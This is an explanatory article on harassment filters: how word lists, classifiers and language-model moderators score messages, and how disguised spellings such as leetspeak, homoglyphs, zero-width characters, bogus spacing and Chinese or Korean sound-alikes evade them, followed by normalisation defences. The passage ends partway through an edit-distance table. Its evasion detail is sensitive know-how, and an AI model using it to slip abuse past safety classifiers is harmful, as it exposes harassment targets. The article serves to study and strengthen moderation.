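# Disguised spelling as a way past harassment filters, and adversarial training as a defence

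## How harassment filters judge a message, and what evading one means

A harassment filter is any automatic system that decides, from the text of a message, whether to block it, hide it or flag it as abusive. Social networks, forums and game chats use these filters because people post far more than human moderators could read. People who send abuse have long evaded them by changing the spelling of words, so that "idiot" becomes idi0t, i.d.i.o.t or id*ot. The recipient can still read the insult, but the filter may not recognise the altered word. Researchers call this kind of disguise obfuscation. One much-studied defence is adversarial training, in which developers alter messages so that they fool the filter, then train the filter on those messages until it classifies them correctly.

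How well a disguised spelling evades a filter depends on how the filter processes text, and filters have done this in quite different ways over the past thirty years.

### From word lists to written policies

The simplest filter is a list of banned words. *Using Crowdsourcing to Improve Profanity Detection* (Sood, Antin and Churchill, 2012) describes how forum hosts shared such lists with one another. The program compares each word of a comment with the list and flags the comment if any word is on it, so the only possible results are a match or no match. Some versions add a stemmer, a small program that strips word endings so that "idiots" also counts as "idiot".

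Pattern rules extend a keyword list, since one rule can cover many spellings. The chat platform Discord describes a pattern as "a bunch of keywords all packed into one" and offers patterns to community moderators partly to counter people who dodge keyword filters. A match can block a message before it is sent.

Hand-written rules can also look at grammar. *Smokey* (Spertus, 1997), an early system for spotting abusive email to political websites, looked beyond vocabulary because only 12% of the abusive messages contained vulgarities, and over a third of the vulgar messages were not abusive. Some of their writers were swearing about a politician whom the recipient also disliked. Smokey's rules checked for patterns such as an insulting word near "you" or a curt command like "get a life". The system turned each message into 47 numbers recording which rules it matched, and a learning program worked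 out from 720 messages which combinations signalled abuse. On a separate test set, Smokey caught 18 of 28 abusive messages and wrongly flagged 10 of 432 harmless ones. One of the ten it missed was written "G E T O V E R I T". Spertus expected an "arms race" in which abusers would learn the rules and work around them.

Smokey learned part of its job from examples, and a statistical classifier learns nearly all of it that way. People first label some thousands of messages as abusive or harmless. The program then breaks each message into features, usually single words and short runs of words, and training gives every feature a weight. To score a new message, a common type of classifier called logistic regression adds up the weights, adds a constant *b*, and squeezes the total *z* into the range from 0 to 1:

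score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose that "idiot" has a weight of 3, "you" has a weight of 0.5, and *b* is −2. Then "you idiot" gives z = 1.5 and a score of 0.82. If the sender types "you idi0t" and that spelling wasn't in the classifier's training data, the weight of 3 is not added, so z falls to −1.5 and the score to 0.18. Other classifiers use runs of letters as features instead of words, so "idi0t" still shares "idi" with "idiot".

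Neural networks replaced the single sum with many layers of calculation. The software splits the message into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and combines the lists in a way that depends on word order. The output is again a score from 0 to 1. Early networks had a fixed vocabulary of whole words and replaced every other word with the same "unknown" token. Later networks mostly split rare words into fragments that are in their vocabulary.

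In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) rebuilt several published hate-speech detectors, including both simple letter-based classifiers and neural networks, and trained each one separately on the same four datasets. The detectors performed about equally well when tested on the dataset they had learned from, but every one did much worse on a different dataset. The labels and training text mattered more than the detector's design, at least on messages that nobody had tampered with.

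Trained classifiers are still widely used. OpenAI runs a free one that returns a true-or-false flag for each message and a score for each category of harm, including harassment.

A classifier of this kind learns the rules from labelled examples rather than from a written policy, so changing a rule requires new training. The newest filters are large language models that take the written policy as part of their input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented one such model, which takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a verdict with its reasoning. To change the rule, a moderator edits the policy text. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement at Meta, where the model outputs its reasoning, a label, and a probability for that label.

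Large language models are slow and expensive by comparison, and OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its policy-reading model. In some areas, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that the larger model examines. If the small classifier misses a disguised insult such as "idi0t", the larger model never receives the message, even though it might easily have understood it.

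Neumann and Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, found that moderation by written policy is often proposed and trialled but not yet widely deployed independently. Its use is spreading, though. In 2026, Android Authority reported that Reddit's new Rules Hub uses language models to judge whether a post breaks the intent of a community's rule, and leaves the choice of penalty to the moderators.

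### Turning a score into a decision

To turn a score into a decision, someone chooses a threshold τ, and the filter flags every message that scores τ or higher. The filter above scores "you idiot" at 0.82, so it flags the message if τ is 0.5 and lets it through if τ is 0.9. Liu and colleagues set τ by trying values on a batch of labelled messages until the errors fall within a target.

Platforms can also use the score to divide the work between software and people. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested models that are given written rules, as a language model is, but return only a choice or a score. They measured how many decisions the models made with a confidence of at least 0.8, and how many of those were right, on the idea that software could handle these cases and leave the rest to people. OpenAI warns customers that its updates may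 require them to recalibrate any thresholds based on its scores.

Moving the threshold usually has little effect on models that reason before answering. Their reasoning has typically determined the label before they output it, so the probabilities cluster near 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues addressed this by having the model reason through the same message several times and averaging the results.

Platforms also weigh signals other than text. *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals* (lyra, 2026) reproduces a 2021 removal notice that listed a text score alongside the account's age, its reputation points and the number of reports against the message.

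### What the evader wants and knows

Let x be the plain message and x′ its disguised version. The evasion succeeds if x would have scored at or above the filter's threshold τ, x′ scores below τ, and the target still takes x′ to mean x. A computer can check the first two conditions, but the third needs human readers. An experiment that skips the third check may count messages as successes even if nobody could understand them.

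Readability is a matter of degree here. Gröndahl and colleagues included an attack that deletes every space in a message, which plainly makes it harder to read. They argued that this would not put off an abuser whose main aim is to reach the target, even if the target has to work a little. (Some respelling has no such aim. As Sood and colleagues note, people also swap in punctuation to censor their own swearing.)

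What the evader can do about the filter's half of the problem depends on how much of the filter is visible:

- **Only the outcome.** The sender sees that one message appeared and another did not. This is the ordinary user's position, and a platform can make it worse by hiding messages without telling the sender. Each attempt yields a single yes or no.
- **The score.** An evader who can submit text and read off a number learns from failures as well. A change that moves the score from 0.82 to 0.60 has not worked yet, but it is clearly worth keeping.
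- **The insides.** Someone who holds the model's weights can calculate which parts of a message push the score up, with no need to guess.

Gröndahl's team assumed an attacker who controls the text completely and has no access to the model's internals, though one of their attacks assumes some knowledge of the training data. Assuming that the attacker has more access can be realistic. OpenAI's free moderation service gives scores to any developer, and anyone can download gpt-oss-safeguard, including its weights. A platform that builds on either one can still keep its policy and threshold private. If the attacker is a casual harasser, giving them the model's weights in an experiment tests something closer to the worst case than the usual case.

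### Measuring a filter on 1,000 messages

Take a made-up set of 100 abusive and 900 harmless messages, roughly the proportion in the comments that Sood's team studied, where 9.4% contained profanity. A filter flags 120 messages, of which 80 are abusive. Its recall, the share of abusive messages that it catches, is 80 out of 100, or 0.80. The other 40 flagged messages are false positives, harmless messages that the filter treats as abusive. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that really are abusive, is 80 out of 120, or 0.67. The F1 score combines the two:

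F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

Now suppose the senders disguise all 100 abusive messages, and 48 of the 80 the filter used to catch get through. The attack success rate is 48 out of 80, or 60%. It leaves out the 20 messages the filter was already missing.

| Situation | Abusive caught | Harmless flagged | Recall | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain spelling | 80 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
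| Plain spelling, higher threshold | 60 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Disguised, original threshold | 32 | 40 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.37 |

The first two rows have nearly the same F1 score, but the second filter silences a quarter as many innocent people and lets through twice as much abuse. Sood and colleagues point out that high precision matters more for a site that deletes comments automatically, and high recall for one that passes flagged comments to a human. One of their own systems flagged a comment if any one of three methods did, and reached a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.64. When they required the trained classifier to agree with at least one of the other two methods, precision rose to 0.90 and recall fell to 0.20.

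Two of these figures can mislead. Accuracy, the share of all messages that a filter gets right, looks good whenever abuse is rare. In the same study, one shared word list was 91% accurate but caught only 37% of the profane comments, and a filter that flagged nothing would have been about 90.6% accurate. The attack success rate can make a weak filter look good. If a second filter caught only 30 of the 100 abusive messages in plain spelling and missed 3 of those once they were disguised, its attack success rate would be 10%, against 60% for the first filter. It would still catch less disguised abuse than the first filter (27 messages against 32).

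### Why people can read idi0t

The evader must also keep the message readable, which turns out to be the easier part. *R34D1NG W0RD5 W1TH NUMB3R5* (Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras, 2008) tested leetspeak, the habit of replacing letters with digits or symbols that look like them. Spanish students saw a string of characters for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to notice it, then a second string in capitals, and pressed a button to say whether the second was a real word. Readers answer faster if the first string has already activated the word in their minds.

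Students in the first experiment took an average of 651 milliseconds to respond to a word when the same word was flashed first. They took 655 milliseconds when at least three letters in the flashed word were replaced with look-alike digits (M4T3R14L before MATERIAL), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Wrong letters in the same places slowed them to 668 milliseconds. In a second experiment, the corresponding times were 558, 563 and 607 milliseconds. Look-alike symbols worked as well as digits, and none of the students knew leetspeak beforehand.

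In the second experiment, symbols that resembled no particular letter slowed readers less than wrong letters did (581 milliseconds against 607). This is relevant to masking, the practice of replacing letters with asterisks or similar signs. The researchers think a wrong letter sends the reader towards other words. An asterisk in id*ot presumably just leaves a gap, though they did not test asterisks themselves.

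These were single words after a brief flash, and whole sentences may be harder. In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) had thirty students read sentences in which about 40% of the words had two letters swapped. The students read normal text at 255 words a minute. They slowed to 227 when the swapped letters were inside words, 189 when they were at the end, and 163 when they were at the beginning. They still answered comprehension questions accurately, although half said they had not understood a few words.

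Replacing letters slows readers much more than swapping them. Rayner's team cite earlier work in which reading time doubled when similar-looking letters replaced the right ones inside words, and tripled when the replacements looked different. This seems to conflict with the finding on digits. One likely reason is that a wrong letter suggests a wrong word, whereas a 4 in the middle of a word can only be read as the A it resembles. The tasks also differed considerably. A harasser can usually get past a filter by disguising one or two words in a message, so the target's reading slows by only a fraction of these amounts.

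*Breaking the boundaries*, a 2023 paper on word recognition, describes a common account of this tolerance, in which the layers of the visual system that identify letters accept some distortion in their shape. A text filter receives a sequence of character codes rather than shapes. In the standard coding, the letter o is 111 and the digit 0 is 48.

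## Ways of disguising an abusive word, and why filters miss them

When a program compares character codes, "idi0t" differs from "idiot" as much as "idiom" does. Senders exploit this with many kinds of disguised spelling, and a spelling that defeats one kind of filter can leave another almost unaffected.

### An old habit

Leetspeak began in the 1980s, before the web, on bulletin board systems, which were computers that people dialled into to exchange messages and files. The name comes from "elite", a status that gave favoured users access to restricted folders, games and chat rooms. Email spammers used similar tricks, including scrambled words and look-alike characters (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025, *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*). According to *Fall of Giants* (2021), the security team Avanan found in late 2018 that phishers were putting invisible characters inside malicious web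 addresses, which got past Microsoft's protections for Office 365.

People often spell words oddly for reasons other than evasion. They mistype, write "wooow" for emphasis, or respell words to show which group they belong to. Guo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Pronunciation*, collected posts from RedNote, a Chinese social platform, in which writers had swapped characters for others that sound similar. They kept 250 offensive posts and 250 harmless ones, and found that the swaps in the harmless posts were mostly wordplay and typing errors. A filter that treated every strange spelling as a sign of abuse would punish those writers too.

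### What a disguise changes

The best-known disguises replace letters. In leetspeak, the reader can see the replacement but still recognizes the word. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), a study of chat on the online gaming platform, places such spellings on a scale from "n00b" to much denser strings of symbols. In one exchange, after the platform blocked out a user's message with hash signs, the user typed "what's your" and then "n@me" as a separate message.

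Replacing a letter with a homoglyph makes no change that the reader can see. One Cyrillic letter looks exactly like the Latin o in most fonts, but its code is 1086 instead of 111. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Cooper, Surdeanu and Blanco (2023) built a dataset of 90,788 tweets with homoglyphs in offensive words. They describe such tweets as hard to collect because so many replacements are possible. Word lists have the same difficulty, because searching for a disguised spelling requires first guessing which letters have changed.

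Masking removes information that the other two methods preserve, so readers have to work out the word from the remaining letters and the rest of the sentence. This is easy with "id*ot", because no other common English word fits, but "f**l" could be "fool", "fail", "feel", "full" or several others.

Other disguises use only ordinary letters, adding, dropping, repeating or swapping them, as in "idiiot", "idot" and "idoit". These look like typing errors and contain no unusual symbols for a filter to detect. When Gröndahl and colleagues wrote a program to make such errors, they let it swap only two letters inside a word, never the first or last. They wanted the result to stay readable, not to look like another word, and to get past a spell checker. How well a change works depends on the word. *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems* (Aggarwal and Zesch, 2022) shows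 twelve disguises of the word "researcher". Removing its inner vowels gives "rsrchr", which most people could work out, but the same change turns "idiot" into "idt", which is harder to recognise.

A sender can disguise a word by changing its boundaries while keeping every letter in order. They can put dots, dashes, underscores or spaces between the letters (i.d.i.o.t), or delete the spaces between words (youareanidiot). Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018), in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, call the first method bogus segmentation.

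Invisible characters can also disguise a word from a filter without changing how it looks on screen. Unicode, the standard that assigns each character a code, includes some characters with no width. They have legitimate uses, such as joining several emoji into one or marking where a long word may break across lines. *Fall of Giants* identifies 24 characters that an evader could misuse. With one of them between each pair of letters in "idiot", a reader still sees the ordinary word, but the filter receives nine codes instead of five.

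The last group keeps the sound and changes the spelling, as in "eediot". A digit can stand for a sound as well as a shape, as in "d8ing", quoted in the Roblox study, where the 8 has to be said aloud. Aggarwal and Zesch also tried the linguists' phonetic alphabet, but only as an extreme case, since few people outside linguistics would write or read an insult that way.

Senders combine these disguises, and they can also evade filters without changing any spelling, by using an emoji, a piece of community slang or a sarcastic compliment. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of fans of romance games, found that nearly 40% of the toxic passages on the Chinese platform Weibo used some form of variation, but only about 5% used sound-alike or look-alike characters.

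### What Chinese and Korean writing add

Many Chinese characters consist of parts that are themselves characters, so a sender can split a character by writing its parts side by side. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 树 ("tree"), written as 木又寸. A reader can recombine the parts by eye, but a filter receives three ordinary characters that mean, roughly, "wood", "again" and "inch".

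Sound offers even more ways to disguise a word. Mandarin has only about 400 syllables, not counting tones, so many characters sound the same or nearly the same. One post that Guo's team collected reads "This building is sheltered from the wind," but spoken aloud it sounds very close to "This idiot has gone crazy." The unfamiliar spelling of idi0t at least gives a filter something to detect, but every word in this post is real, common and harmless.

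Guo's team describe exact sound-alikes as the easy cases. Users far more often choose characters that sound only similar, with a different tone or a neighbouring consonant such as "zh" for "z". They also use Latin letters, usually pinyin (the standard romanisation), or digits, because the word for "four", for example, differs from the word for "die" only in tone. A writer can shorten the pinyin to initials, but readers may then be unsure of the meaning. Yang's team point out that "SR" could stand for killing someone or for a birthday.

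These disguises make text harder to read, some more than others. Annotators for Yang's team rated disguised sentences from 1 (unreadable) to 5 (fully readable). Full pinyin averaged 4.4 and sound-alike characters 4.2, while split characters and pinyin initials averaged 3.5. The team had discarded every sentence that scored below 3, so these averages overstate how readable the disguises are.

The Korean alphabet, Hangul, groups letters into square blocks, one for each syllable, with a first consonant, a vowel and sometimes a final consonant. Korean readers take in text block by block and can often still read it when blocks change places. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 오랜만에 (o-raen-man-e, "after a long time") rearranged as 오만랜에 (o-man-raen-e).

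They also give one that uses a mild insult. The word 바보 (ba-bo) means "fool". Written as 밥오 (bab-o) it sounds the same, because in Korean speech a final consonant slides over to the next syllable when that syllable starts with a vowel. The sender has moved one letter across a boundary. But standard Korean text gives each finished block its own code, so both codes change, and a filter that compares them finds nothing in common between the two spellings. (If it first took the blocks apart into letters, they would be nearly identical.)

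Lee's team took their rules from disguised text on sites such as Google Maps and Booking.com, and checked that people could undo the disguises. They gave three native speakers 500 sentences, each combining two to four categories of disguise, and measured how closely the restored text matched the original on a 100-point scale based on shared letter sequences. The speakers averaged 82, while a language model the team had trained on the same kinds of disguise scored 36.

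### "Idiot" in a word list and in a word-based classifier

A word list needs an exact match, so almost any change to a word defeats it unless the software reverses that change first. Most filters convert text to lower case, for example, so writing "IdIoT" doesn't help the sender. Some filters search for the banned string anywhere in a message, even inside longer words. These would catch "youareanidiot", but they would also flag "butter" if the list included "butt". Pattern rules do better, but somebody has to anticipate each type of disguise. Aggarwal and Zesch note that a rule for letters separated by dashes is fairly easy to write.

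A word-based classifier's failures are harder to notice. An unfamiliar spelling adds nothing to the weighted sum. An early neural network replaces the spelling with an "unknown" symbol, whose learned meaning comes from whatever rare words the training data happened to contain.

Gröndahl's team found this by accident when they tested several hate-speech detectors on tweets that were offensive but not hateful. Most of the detectors wrongly labelled the majority of the tweets hateful. One let 89% through, but because its vocabulary was small, not because it could tell offensive tweets from hateful ones. On average, more than 40% of the words in each tweet were unknown to it, and in its training data the symbol for unknown words was associated with harmless messages. A sender who garbled every word would therefore have got past it too. If the symbol had been associated with hateful messages instead,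 the detector would have flagged people for typing errors and unusual names.

Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, found a similar effect by testing the system from the outside. Perspective, from Google and its sister company Jigsaw, scores how toxic a comment is. A sentence ending "you're an idiot" scored 84%, but the same sentence with "idiiot" scored 20%. Most misspelt and random words, entered on their own, got the same score, 34%, as one would expect if the system treated them all as unknown.

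They also found that a respelling that worked in one sentence would probably work in others, because a word missing from the filter's vocabulary is missing in every message. Senders can therefore share successful spellings. These spellings can stop working when the filter is updated, though. The "idiiot" sentence scored 94% when Gröndahl's team tried it again in 2018, after Google had updated Perspective.

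### "Idiot" in pieces

Later networks use fragments called subwords, which developers build by repeatedly joining letters and pieces that often appear together in a large body of text. A common word may be a single subword, while a rare one is split into several. Because the vocabulary normally includes single letters and digits, the software can represent almost any spelling without the unknown symbol.

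A model might read "idiot" as one piece but split "idi0t" into "idi", "0" and "t". It has read "idiot" in thousands of hostile sentences and has learned what it means. It has seen "0" and "t" in prices, dates, product codes and all sorts of broken words, so what it has learned about them has little to do with insults. Sperduti and Moreo report that Benamar and colleagues tested this with 100 misspelt words from each of three collections of French text. They compared the pieces that two French language models produced for each misspelling with those for the correct word. On a scale where 100% means identical, the average similarity was 39% for medical text, 27% for emails and 19% for legal text. These misspellings were accidental, and someone deliberately breaking up a word could presumably lower the similarity at least as much.

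Replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets can produce a word that isn't in a model's vocabulary. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a paper on attacks against automatic fact-checkers, explains that these lookalikes (homoglyphs) and invisible characters cause a model to read a word as an unknown symbol or split it into the wrong fragments. *All You Need is "Leet"* (2025) reports that the filter Perspective returned no score for some sentences in heavy leetspeak, only a message that it needed more training data for that language. The platform then has to decide what to do with the unscored message.

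A subword model can still use the rest of the sentence. In "you are such an idi0t", the first four words strongly suggest an insult, and a model that weighs each piece against its neighbours can use them. Large language models also work in fragments, which is one reason they can often recover a disguised word when a smaller filter can't.

### Counting letter sequences

A filter that uses short sequences of letters doesn't need a word to be in its vocabulary. Whether it recognises a disguised word depends on how many of the original sequences survive. With an underscore marking each edge of the word, "_idiot_" contains five three-character sequences: _id, idi, dio, iot and ot_.

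In the earlier classifier, "idiot" had a weight of 3, "you" had 0.5 and the constant was −2. If its developers replace the weight for "idiot" with a weight of 0.6 for each of the word's five sequences, the plain word still adds 3 and "you idiot" still scores 0.82. Each sequence that a disguise destroys lowers the total by 0.6, and the new sequences it creates, such as "di0", add nothing because they did not appear in the training data.

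| Message | Sequences kept, out of 5 | Total z | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| you idiot | 5 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| you idiiot | 4 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| you idi ot | 3 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| you idi0t | 2 | −0.3 | 0.43 |
| you id*ot | 2 | −0.3 | 0.43 |
| you idoit | 1 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| you 1d10t | 0 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| you i.d.i.o.t | 0 | −1.5 | 0.18 |

With a threshold of 0.5, this filter catches "idiiot", which the word-based classifier would have scored at 0.18, but narrowly misses "idi0t". Swapping the two middle letters changes more sequences than replacing one of them, because the swap changes every sequence except the first. The dots in "i.d.i.o.t" change every sequence.

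That last result depends on whether the software deletes punctuation before counting. If it does, "i.d.i.o.t" becomes "idiot" again and scores 0.82. All the detectors that Gröndahl's team rebuilt deleted punctuation. Deleting punctuation doesn't restore "id*ot", which becomes "idot" and still keeps only two sequences. Invisible characters split up a word as the dots do, but a rule written for punctuation may not remove them. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), which tested detectors of AI-written text, found that inserting zero-width characters reduced the similarity between the altered and original text to 0.000, measured on three-letter sequences.

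Giving every sequence equal weight is a simplification. Training on real messages would give little weight to "ot_", which also ends "not" and "got", and to "_id", which also begins "idea". The sequences in the middle of the word would get more weight, although "dio" also appears in "radio" and "iot" in "riot". A change in the middle would then lower the score more than the count suggests, and "idi0t" would score below 0.43.

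Real filters of this type also mix sequence lengths. Two of the detectors that Gröndahl's team rebuilt used every sequence of one to five characters. Shorter sequences are more likely to survive a disguised spelling ("idi0t" keeps four of the six character pairs in "_idiot_"), but they are weaker evidence of abuse because they also appear in many harmless words.

### Moving the spaces

Removing spaces does the most harm to word-based models, because they depend on knowing where one word ends and the next begins. "Youareanidiot" is a single string that the vocabulary doesn't contain, so the whole message becomes one unknown symbol, as does "haveaniceday". The model must therefore give the insult and the pleasantry the same score. When Gröndahl's team removed the spaces from hateful messages, every word-based detector's F1 score fell to 0.01 or less, while the two letter-based detectors still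 scored about 0.55.

The letter-based detectors also got worse, from a starting score of 0.75. Removing the spaces keeps the letter sequences inside each word but destroys those that mark its edges. In "youareanidiot" the filter loses "_id" (the underscore marks a space), and if another word follows, it loses "ot_" as well. Gröndahl's team suggest that sequences at the beginnings and ends of words may be especially important for classification.

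Adding spaces is a weaker attack on word-based models. A split word such as "idi ot" becomes two unknown symbols, but any word the sender leaves whole still counts. A single space inside each word did not change the F1 score of the two letter-based detectors.

Putting spaces or dashes between every letter weakens filters much more. Aggarwal and Zesch trained a range of filters, from simple classifiers to DistilBERT (a compact version of Google's language model BERT), and tested them against all twelve disguises on four datasets. Dashes between letters lowered the F1 score by 13% to 25%, depending on the dataset, and spaces lowered it by 10% to 21%. Dropping one letter lowered it by 9% to 13%, leetspeak by 6% to 12%, and alternating capitals by at most 4%. These averages include tests that disguised a random word or every word, so they are better for comparing disguises than for predicting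 how often one would succeed.

Underscores between the letters reduced the filters' performance by only 12% to 14%, although they look much the same as dashes to a reader. One likely explanation is that software that splits text into words often treats an underscore as part of the word and a dash as a break.

### Why the insult matters more than the words around it

In the weighted sum, disguising "you" and leaving "idiot" alone lowers the score only from 0.82 to 0.73, still well above a threshold of 0.5. Disguising "idiot" instead lowers it to 0.18. The insult contributes most to the score, and the sender knows which word it is because they chose it for its force.

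Aggarwal and Zesch tested whether people know which words to disguise. They asked three university graduates who were active on social media to imagine they were trying to fool a filter. For each of 100 hateful tweets, the volunteers picked and ranked the three words they would disguise. The researchers built a scored list of words from these choices and used it to disguise just one word in each test message.

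On that dataset, disguising one word picked at random lowered the F1 score by 3%. The drop was 5% for a random noun, verb, adjective or adverb, and 13% for a word from the volunteers' list. Disguising every word longer than three letters lowered the score by 16%. A sender could therefore do most of this damage by disguising one word from the list, leaving the rest of the message readable.

The researchers made another list by extracting from a trained neural network the words that pushed it hardest towards labelling a text as hate. Disguising one word from that list also caused a 13% drop. The comparison is slightly unfair to an attacker with inside access, since the list came from one network and the researchers used it against all their filters. Even so, choosing words by ordinary intuition worked as well as choosing them with partial access to a network's workings. Wang, Wang and colleagues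 (2026) similarly found in *SinoGlyphBench* that, when large language models read Chinese, altering the words that decided the label did more harm than altering the words around them.

How much a sender gains from disguising one word depends on how concentrated the abuse is. Disguising words from standard lists of hateful words reduced the filters' performance by 11% on the tweets that the volunteers had worked with, which other researchers had collected by searching for known hate phrases. On a second set of tweets, with fewer swear words, the same lists reduced performance by only 1%, because they rarely matched anything. The list taken from the neural network still reduced it by 13%. Those tweets also contained words that mattered a great deal to the filters, but a general list of insults would not include them.

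Sperduti and Moreo describe a 2007 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which misspelling up to 40% of the words did surprisingly little harm to topic classifiers. An article about shipping mentions ships, ports and cargo repeatedly, so many of those words will still be spelled correctly, whereas an abusive message may contain its insult only once.

Rodriguez and Rojas–Galeano found that some words are easier to disguise than others. They took 24 comments that Perspective had scored as toxic and generated 1,000 randomly disguised versions of each, changing only the toxic words, at both a mild and a heavy setting. The more toxic terms a comment contained, and the longer they were, the further its score tended to fall. The mild setting often left short words unchanged or only capitalised a letter or two. Comments built around "moron" were also comparatively bad at evading Perspective at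 that setting, because the researchers' list replaced most of the word's letters with the same letters in capitals.

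## Undoing the disguise before the filter reads the text

Most disguises work by changing character codes, so an obvious defence is to change them back. A normaliser is a program that converts disguised text to standard spelling before the filter reads it. The filter stays the same, and when senders take up a new trick, an engineer only has to write a function that reverses it. Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov (2022), in *Adversarial Text Normalization*, contrast this with retraining, in which developers must collect or generate examples of the new trick, train the model again and redeploy it. Normalising adds some computing time to every message, and the normaliser sometimes guesses wrong about what the sender meant.

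### One sentence, six steps

The made-up sentence below uses more tricks than a real sender would need. The bullet in "cl•own" stands for an invisible character, the letters of "ｄｕｍｂ" are wide versions used in East Asian typesetting, and the "α" in "totαl" is a Greek alpha.

| Step | Sentence afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| None (as sent) | you ｄｕｍｂ cl•own, you totαl 1d10t, you stuppid l.o.s.e.r |
| Remove invisible characters | you ｄｕｍｂ clown, you totαl 1d10t, you stuppid l.o.s.e.r |
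| Convert styled characters to plain ones | you dumb clown, you totαl 1d10t, you stuppid l.o.s.e.r |
| Map look-alike characters to one form | you dumb clown, you total 1d10t, you stuppid l.o.s.e.r |
| Reverse leetspeak | you dumb clown, you total idiot, you stuppid l.o.s.e.r |
| Rejoin split words | you dumb clown, you total idiot, you stuppid loser |
| Correct spelling | you dumb clown, you total idiot, you stupid loser |

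Every step works here because the sentence suits it. The order of the steps also matters. If the sender had written "1.d.1.0.t", the program would need to rejoin the word before running a leetspeak step that checks whole words against a dictionary, because that step would otherwise find only single characters.

### Invisible, styled and borrowed characters

Deleting invisible characters takes one line of code and does almost no damage in English, but other languages need some of them. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Unicode Technical Standard 39, 2026) gives the example of a Persian word that means "names of" without an invisible character and "a letter" with one. The Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka" also looks wrong without one. For usernames and similar identifiers, the standard recommends allowing these characters only where a script needs them, and a normaliser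 can use the same rule to decide which to delete.

The next step, compatibility normalisation, replaces characters that Unicode defines as variants of others with their plain equivalents. These include wide letters, bold mathematical letters, circled numbers and the joined "fi" of printed books. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) warns against applying it blindly, since it erases distinctions that sometimes carry meaning (2⁵ becomes 25). This loss usually matters little for a harassment filter. The bigger limitation is that the step never alters the basic letters, digits and punctuation on an English keyboard, so it cannot undo disguises such as "idi0t" and "i.d.i.o.t".

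It also leaves the Greek alpha alone, because alpha is a letter in its own right. For look-alikes of this kind, Technical Standard 39 supplies a table that assigns each character a prototype, the character that stands for everything resembling it. To compute what the standard calls the skeleton of a string, a program:

1. separates accented letters into letter and accent;
2. deletes invisible characters;
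3. replaces every remaining character with its prototype;
4. repeats the separation of accents.

Two strings count as confusable if their skeletons are identical, as with "paypal" and the same word containing a Cyrillic a. Right-to-left text needs some reordering before this comparison.

The Consortium designed skeletons for comparing strings, and says that they "should definitely not be used as a 'normalization' of identifiers". A filter that normalized text this way would miss "1diot", because the table maps the digit 1 to a lower-case l, which gives the skeleton "ldiot". Converting both "1diot" and "idiot" to capitals first solves this, because the table also maps capital I to l, so "1DIOT" and "IDIOT" share the skeleton "lDlOT". But the same fix fails on "1oser", where the 1 stands for an l, because the skeleton of "1OSER" is "lOSER" and that of "LOSER" is "LOSER".

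The table and compatibility normalisation also convert 31 characters differently, as a developer writing as paultendo found in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. One is the long s of eighteenth-century printing, which the table converts to f because of its shape and compatibility normalisation converts to s because of its meaning. A program that ran the table first would turn "ſtupid" into "ftupid". Running compatibility normalisation first avoids all 31 conflicts, because it replaces those characters before the program consults the table.

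### Digits, dots and missing spaces

A program that reverses leetspeak has to choose between possible letters. If 1 can stand for "i" or "l" and 0 stands for "o", then "1d10t" could be "idiot", "idlot", "ldiot" or "ldlot", and a dictionary rules out all but the first. A dictionary can't resolve "fa1l", because "fail" and "fall" are both words. The program must also leave real digits alone. Restricting it to strings that mix letters with digits protects "10", but "mp3" and "4th" still need exceptions.

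Rejoining split words can cause similar errors. Bitton's team used a program that splits a message at its spaces and counts the punctuation marks inside each piece, ignoring any at the beginning or end. If a piece contains few marks, or looks like a web address, the program leaves it alone. Otherwise it replaces the surplus marks with spaces and joins the single characters that result. "Don't" stays unchanged because it contains only one mark. But a rule that joins every run of single letters will also turn "I got a B" into "I got aB". Neither rule rejoins "idi ot", because its pieces are longer than one letter. A program that joins any two neighbouring pieces that form a word would rejoin it, but would also turn "now here" into "nowhere".

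If the sender has deleted the spaces, the program can try to split the string into dictionary words. *All You Need is "Leet"* proposes this method but notes that one string may have several solutions. For example, "pushthebutton" can be "push the button" or "push the butt on". A program would normally prefer the split whose words are more common together, but that requires a statistical model of the language, which is slower than a lookup table.

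### Edit distance

Spelling correction needs a measure of how different two words are. The usual measure is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other.

A program finds it by comparing ever longer beginnings of the two words. Let *d(i, j)* be the distance between the first *i* letters of one word and the first *j* letters of the other. Then

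d(i, j) = the smallest of d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, and d(i−1, j−1) + c

where *c* is 0 if the *i*th letter of one word equals the *j*th letter of the other, and 1 if not. The three options correspond to deleting a letter, inserting one, and keeping or substituting one. For "idot" and "idiot", the program fills in this grid from the top left:

| | (none) | i | d | i | o | t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
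| **(none)** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
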